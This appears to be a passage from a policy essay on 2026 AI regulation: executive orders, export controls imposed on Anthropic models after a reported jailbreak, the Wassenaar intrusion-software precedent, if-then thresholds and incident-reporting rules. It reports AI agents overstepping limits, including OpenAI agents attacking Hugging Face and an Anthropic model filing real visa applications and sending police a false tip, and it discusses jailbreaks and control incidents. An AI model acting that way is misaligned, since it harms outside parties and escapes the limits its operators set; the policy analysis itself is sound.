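President Trump gave another reason for holding back on May 21, when he called off an executive order on voluntary testing of new models hours before he was due to sign it. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're leading China" and reports that he said he did not want to get in the way.

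Sacks had lobbied Trump against the order, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks believes regulation would make the United States fall behind China in a potentially existential race. Sacks also feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Most Republican voters seem less worried about testing. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security.

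The draft order allowed up to 90 days for testing. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Tews (2026) in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* that many people considered that "an eternity" in AI. He noted that companies had released about six models in one recent 90-day period. The order Trump signed on June 2 reduced the testing limit to 30 days.

If Chinese developers are six months behind, and delaying a release delays research by the same amount, a 90-day delay would use up half the American lead and a 30-day delay a sixth. But a company can use a finished model internally and train its successor while officials test it, so customers would bear most of the delay. The company would still lose some revenue, which it might have spent on research. The delay need not affect the government's own access, since its testers would have the model before anyone else.

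Concern about China can also be a reason to restrict a model, and Lutnick cited it for the June order. Sacks defended that order only three weeks after opposing voluntary tests. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. According to Lawfare, he said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

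Sacks could oppose routine reviews of every model and support emergency action against one without contradicting himself. But in June he defended acting on an unconfirmed risk signal. His two positions suggest he objects more to standing rules than to acting early.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a different reason not to rely on restricting models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even if dangerous people get hold of a model or its training fails to make it behave well. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and write that it "must become central". Against cyberattacks, resilience could mean repairing software faster, keeping reliable backups and preparing hospitals to treat patients while their computers are down.

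They do not oppose all regulation. They want serious reform of the institutions that govern AI and accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time". They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They are equally critical of people who see slower progress in AI as the main way to keep society safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a related view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that people learned to live with.

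Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of its effects. A government could adopt their whole programme and still suspend a dangerous model, but resilience would make less depend on that decision. If hospitals can keep working during an intrusion, leaving a dangerous model available does less harm, and regulators can demand stronger evidence before restricting one.

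But this protection takes time to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Frazier says that the cybersecurity agency CISA has lost staff and is not rehiring fast enough. One official also cited weak government defences as the reason for the June order. Someone can agree with Kapoor and colleagues about the long term and still think that a country should restrict models sooner while its defences are weak.

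### The precedent of "intrusion software"

Moussouris compared the June order to an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. It cannot bind its members, who put the controls into their own law. In December 2013, its 41 members added "intrusion software" to the control list. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the change to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

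Under the definition, intrusion software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract data or alter a program's normal operation so that the program would carry out outside instructions. Wassenaar members controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

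The control on technology also affected defenders. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program made in another country. To prove the flaw is real, the researcher writes a short exploit that gets past the program's protections and makes it run an outside command. The exploit could fit the definition of intrusion software. The researcher might then need an export licence to send the maker a technical explanation of how to build the exploit, even though the maker needs that explanation to repair the flaw.

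The Commerce Department's first attempt to apply the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was especially broad. It proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The requirement would have covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, as well as proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that could exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

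The department received almost 300 comments. Critics found the wording too broad and feared that it could cripple legitimate research, according to the department's later account in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021). In joint comments with other civil-society groups, the digital-rights group EFF (2015) described serious human-rights abuses that surveillance exports had made possible, but warned that the proposal would affect important security research and testing tools.

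Controls elsewhere were already causing problems. In 2015, HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan whose sponsor buys the flaws researchers demonstrate and immediately reports them to the products' makers. Threatpost reports that HP could not find a clear way to get licences as quickly as the contest required. The company had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, but would not confirm the figure. The contest went ahead without HP, and its organiser looked for another sponsor.

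It took years to repair the controls:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Wassenaar members agree to control intrusion software |
| May 2015 | The Commerce Department proposes its version |
| March 2016 | Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker abandons that version and promises to renegotiate |
| December 2016 | Other members do not accept narrower wording |
| December 2017 | Members exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
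| October 2021 | The Commerce Department publishes a new rule |
| March 2022 | The American rule takes effect |

Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* describes the letter in which Pritzker announced her decision. Moussouris then joined the talks as one of two outside technical experts. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she wrote that licensing under the original wording could have added days or weeks to the response to an attack such as WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

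The 2017 changes exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also narrowed the software control to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates. Hinck noted that the basic definition was still broad and might catch legitimate tools used for other purposes. The American rule of 2021 added a licence exception for most destinations, and Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* reports one last postponement. Defenders waited four years for the international exemptions and more than eight for a workable American version to take effect.

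In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) partly blame the process, because the members had changed the control list with little public discussion. They also see a parallel with strong encryption, to which Wassenaar members extended controls in 1998. The European Union abolished its internal controls on encryption in 2000, and the United States soon relaxed its own towards EU members and other Western countries.

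The Wassenaar precedent has a serious weakness as an argument for waiting. Governments had already used surveillance software against dissidents when Wassenaar members adopted their controls, and the controls still hurt defenders. The members mistakenly defined dangerous tools by technical functions that defensive tools often share. A regulator could make that mistake before or after a danger is confirmed. The precedent is better evidence for consulting specialists first, as the Commerce Department did in 2015. The resulting criticism stopped the proposal before it took effect in the United States, whereas Anthropic had to obey the June 2026 order the same day.

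The long delay may not be typical either. Dozens of governments had to agree to change the Wassenaar text, but the Commerce Department could by itself lift its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so in 18 days. However, the Wassenaar controls may not have achieved much. Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

### Errors too large to learn from

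Trial and error fails if the first error is a catastrophe. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, regulators would learn a great deal from it, but only after many people had died. Wildavsky had recognised this problem ten years before his book. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) said that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

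Supporters of waiting can reply that this exception should stay narrow, because many signals about AI concern harms that people recover from. This reply is strong for the single exploit in Amazon's report but weaker for a model that could attack thousands of hospitals at once. Any one hospital might recover, but there might not be enough specialists to help all of them in time.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, argues that governments can estimate the cost of a disaster before suffering one. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Regulators could then compare the estimates with the cost of a restriction. The estimates would be very uncertain, though, because insurers have records of past terrorist attacks but none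 of an AI catastrophe. A high estimate would not automatically justify a ban, because a government could instead require the developer to insure against the damage.

Wildavsky's argument suggests another compromise, which is to release models in stages. He relied on small trials, and releasing a model to the whole world in one day is a very large trial. A staged release is closer to what he described, because the developer can correct a problem before millions of people have the model. But he also wanted many people to try many different things, and a stage limited to twenty approved customers would miss much of what the public would discover.

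Waiting also requires someone to notice the harm, and investigators may never connect an attack with the model used in it. A government that intends to wait therefore needs incident reports and developers' records of misuse from the start, and it may have to compel companies to provide them.

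## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

On June 12, 2026, officials and Anthropic had one afternoon to decide what Amazon's jailbreak report meant and how to respond. Supporters of trigger thresholds want developers and regulators to settle such questions before anyone knows which company the answer will hurt. Developers and regulators would write down which test results or events call for which responses, then apply those rules when one occurs.

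A threshold can justify restricting a model before it has harmed anyone, as supporters of early action want. It also addresses one of the complaints about the June order by limiting officials' freedom to improvise. People can agree on a threshold even if they disagree about how likely the danger is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help novices build weapons gives up little by accepting precautions that apply only if it does.

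### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a given dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, which had adopted such commitments a year before his essay.

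A complete commitment has five parts. For hacking, it might work like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Capability: the developer names the ability it fears, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
2. Test: it has the model attack ten simulated networks, with a fixed set of tools and a fixed amount of time.
3. Trigger threshold: it decides beforehand that success on three or more networks counts as having the ability.
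4. Safeguard: a model that reaches the threshold needs a classifier that blocks requests for intrusions, and strong protection against theft of its files. Until both are ready, the developer does not release it.
5. Condition for lifting: the developer may release the model once outside specialists have attacked the classifier for two weeks without finding a universal jailbreak.

The threshold should be lower than the level that would be dangerous, because developers test only occasionally and models improve between tests. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the tasks that the newest models can handle grows by nearly half in two months.

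A rule for jailbreaks could have helped in June. It might have required Anthropic to fix, within a set number of days, any jailbreak that produced an exploit weaker models could not produce, and to suspend Fable 5 immediately if someone found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about Amazon's finding, but they would have known which experiment to run, and Anthropic could have tested other models on the tasks before the shutdown instead of after it. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could supply the categories for such a rule.

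### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Several developers published policies of this kind in 2023 and 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore sets the thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether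 they pass.

This system had its most serious trial in August 2026. After several days of testing Astra, an upcoming model, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE, Astra was the first OpenAI model that might qualify for the critical rating. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, that OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

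OpenAI thus slowed its own work after deciding that a model might have crossed a threshold the company had written more than a year earlier. It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it might have paused for that reason alone. By November it was selling models under the Astra name.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in rules that apply only when a model is released. Bilge cites a talk by OpenAI researchers who said that many of the agents involved were still in training, so a regulator who waited for the launch would have been too late. Thresholds are also of little use without people to apply them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses dangerous capabilities and moved senior researchers elsewhere, which OpenAI denied.

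### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models required. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, so tests might not show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold. Governments had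 also not created the common rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a public safety roadmap and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

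Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read a draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable. He praised the emphasis on public reporting but took the change as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could increase gradually and never reach a point at which anyone raised the alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down together is consistent with it. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause matters mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise under that pressure. The remaining condition is also much weaker, because Anthropic's leaders judge whether both halves of it are met. Two months later, however, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public without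 any such promise, so it was evidently still willing to restrict a release, though not necessarily to stop training.

OpenAI had reserved a similar option in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Companies that fear losing to their rivals will find it hard to keep such promises if their rivals don't. This is a strong argument for putting thresholds into law, which would bind all the competitors at once.

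### California, New York and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They delivered the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The report supports acting on credible evidence of future harm, including evidence from simulations and other industries, and not only on past harm. It recommends more transparency, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. However, it mostly discusses thresholds for deciding which developers a law should cover, which do not oblige anyone to hold back a model. Legislators could base these thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, for instance, or on the model's cost,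 abilities or number of users. The working group warned against relying on computation alone, which is easy to measure before release but only loosely related to danger.

California then passed a milder law, SB 53, and New York and the European Union adopted rules of their own.

| | Whom it covers | What it obliges | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | No. Fines reach $1 million per violation |
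| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar large developers | Similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No. Fines reach $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Companies that sign it, for models that pose "systemic risk" | Define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable; report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Only through the company's promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |

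Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches them. It must then follow that description, so a promise that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable. But the state does not choose the thresholds. A developer can also change them, or drop a commitment to pause, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

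The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and Amazon's jailbreak report would not have met it. The definition covers catastrophic harm, cases where a stolen or uncontrolled model kills or injures someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

The New York legislature's original version of the act banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and created an office to oversee developers. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

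The European code comes closest to Karnofsky's approach. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and to decide in advance which levels they will accept. They may develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding on everyone. The company still judges the risks first and needs no official approval before launch, although the European Commission has separate powers to have a model withdrawn.

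### The federal order of June 2

The US government once had a fixed threshold too. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump repealed the order when he returned to office, and by May 2026 his administration had drafted a replacement.

Trump called off the signing of the order on May 21, when some of the executives he had invited were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks had phoned him that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", one official said. The administration was divided, and Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to go further and make testing compulsory.

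The order Trump signed on June 2 was "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes. The signed order cut the testing period to 30 days, still more than the 14 that some in the industry had wanted, and gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, says in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

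The order gave officials 60 days to design two things. One was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework with three elements:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
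- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the 30 days before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a wait before public release, but the public could wait longer. If those partners then had the model to themselves for 13 days, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first users did, the public would wait 43 days in total.

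Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. So if a model crosses the threshold, its developer may offer the government a preview, but does not have to offer one, add a safeguard or delay anything. The threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

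O'Brien (2026) reports that Senator Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Others thought even a voluntary process was better than none. On May 26, while the order was on hold, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process the White House would respond to a cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models 17 days later.

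They predicted the problem well, but signing the order on May 21 would probably not have prevented it. If the draft had the same 60-day deadline, the framework would not have been due until July 20. It also would not have covered how officials should respond to a jailbreak of a model already on sale.

### A framework the public cannot read

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that officials had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has not published the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on August 4 a larger group of companies discussed the framework at the White House.

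Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of what the private framework contains. It reportedly covers closed models, whose files the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either those abilities or those risks. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and they may have to limit their own employees' access during the review.

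The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that officials worry about most. A voluntary American review would probably not reach Chinese developers anyway, but the exemption matters for American developers, who cannot recall a model once they have released its weights.

The government has good reason to hide the questions in its hacking tests, but much less reason to hide who must do what after a result. If it published the questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American officials most. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold. Developers who don't know cannot plan safeguards around it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two companies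 alike. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Critics with different politics think the review is voluntary in name only. Thierer, who wants less regulation, told Nolan that it was becoming a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that wants more regulation, reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the June export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. But those controls came before the framework, so they are better evidence of what the Commerce Department might do than of how the framework works.

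### The September accord and the October reporting rule

After more incidents in which models broke into outside systems, the administration turned to the companies again. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, uses the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should have:

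- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord commits companies to fix the problems they find, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). But none of its four layers includes a test result that would delay a model's release. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring worked perfectly while the company released a dangerous model. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting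 responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Less than two weeks later, the administration announced something closer to a rule. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but used the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

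On October 9, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full text and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or punish a company that ignored it. Congress has given the task force no authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Companies therefore have strong political reasons to obey the "mandate", but it is not yet a regulation.

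The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A House bill from June would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

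The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with more precise definitions, which Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A jailbreak does not count as a control incident, because a person caused the misbehaviour.

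Under the guidance, companies should also preserve evidence, find the cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Requiring stronger controls before a restart resembles a condition for lifting a restriction, and is clearer than anything the government announced during the June shutdown. But the guidance is only advice, and it would not have applied to Amazon's finding. A company that discovered a similar jailbreak now would presumably report it through Michael's system, but officials have not announced what they would do with the report.

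The timing is also vague. The Philadelphia model sent its false tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If "immediately" means as soon as the company knows, a company that monitors its models badly can comply and still report months late. Hoefer also argues that a candid report could help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

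### Borderline results and unexpected dangers

A published and binding threshold would still depend on a test, and chance affects test results. In the invented hacking test above, a model that reaches three successes in ten counts as dangerous. A model that can break into 40% of such networks would score two or fewer, and pass as safe, about one time in six. A weaker model that can break into 20% would reach the threshold by luck about one time in three. With 100 networks and a threshold of 30, both errors would fall below 2%. But realistic networks are expensive to build, and a more precise score does not help if the exercise imitates a real attack poorly.

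Developers have dealt with uncertainty by acting when they cannot rule a danger out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. This makes them less likely to miss a real danger, but it also makes the trigger a matter of judgment again, because "cannot rule out" depends on how hard the testers tried and how much doubt they will accept. A company under commercial pressure could decide that it has ruled a danger out, and a nervous official could insist that no danger can ever be ruled out.

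Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone thought of. A hacking benchmark would not have predicted that a model would apply for visas. Amazon's report described a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, while most thresholds measure what the underlying model can do. Regulators can add a threshold after each surprise, but they also need a way to respond to the surprise itself.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress authorize the executive branch to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Officials would keep some discretion in emergencies, but a company in Anthropic's position would at least know where to contest the evidence.

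## What the law requires before a regulator may act

Supporters and opponents of early action disagree first about how much evidence a regulator must have and who may check it. Existing laws vary widely on both points. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which lets officials act within hours and gives outsiders few ways to test their reasons. American health law and European law also let regulators act before harm is proven, but usually require them to show their evidence to someone who can overrule them.

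### The Commerce Department's export powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Officials usually control an item by adding it to a public list. They can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment, and the department does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing public rules.

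Neither of the two powers Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic requires officials to show that anyone has been harmed. One covers the danger he named, diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The letter is public only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the first ground some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The rule concerns a few countries' intelligence services, yet it cut off a small American company's staff in Canada from the models.

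### Whether using a model is an export

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on its staff, US rules treat this as an export to India (a "deemed export"), since she could take what she learned home. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

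The deemed-export rule covers the release of "technology" or source code, and Fable 5's users probably received neither. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's source code or weights, the numbers that make it work. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

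The Harvard essay argues that the risk of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The government could argue that access can therefore lead to a model's theft, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of distillation. The essay compares this risk to that of releasing object code, the version of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the same rules exempt object code.

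*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might count as technology if it helps someone build attack software. That could cover a working exploit but not a recipe or a translated letter, which the order also blocked. Officials would therefore have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The order's legal basis is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights and weakest for ordinary users.

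If access does count as an export, Anthropic's customers are affected too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that their internal tools may automatically send foreign employees' requests to a restricted model.

### What a court may check

Most US agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act. They must publish proposed rules and consider comments, and a court can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. Congress exempted export controls from these requirements, including the provisions on judicial review, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, had called a similar exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and recommended repealing it.

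A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It claimed that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. The judge never decided whether the order was lawful.

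Companies can also appeal many export decisions to the under secretary who heads the department's export bureau. That would have been an odd remedy in this case, because the under secretary's superior had signed the order.

More of the usual rules applied in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had acted illegally when they labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, but the company could not.

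Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied it a proper chance to respond before they acted. Both are constitutional violations, so Anthropic could make similar claims against an export order. She also found the designation arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Anthropic could not make that claim against an export order. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending in an appeals court in Washington.

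### Lead and benzene

No American health statute governs frontier models, but US courts have spent decades deciding how much evidence a regulator needs to act on an uncertain danger. Two rulings show the range of their answers.

The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act against fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged a rule that cut the amount of lead in petrol, arguing that the Act required proof of actual harm. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger comes before harm, and that the agency could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". Either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a lesser one could count as a danger. The agency still had to justify its conclusions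 rationally, and it had published its evidence and taken comments on it.

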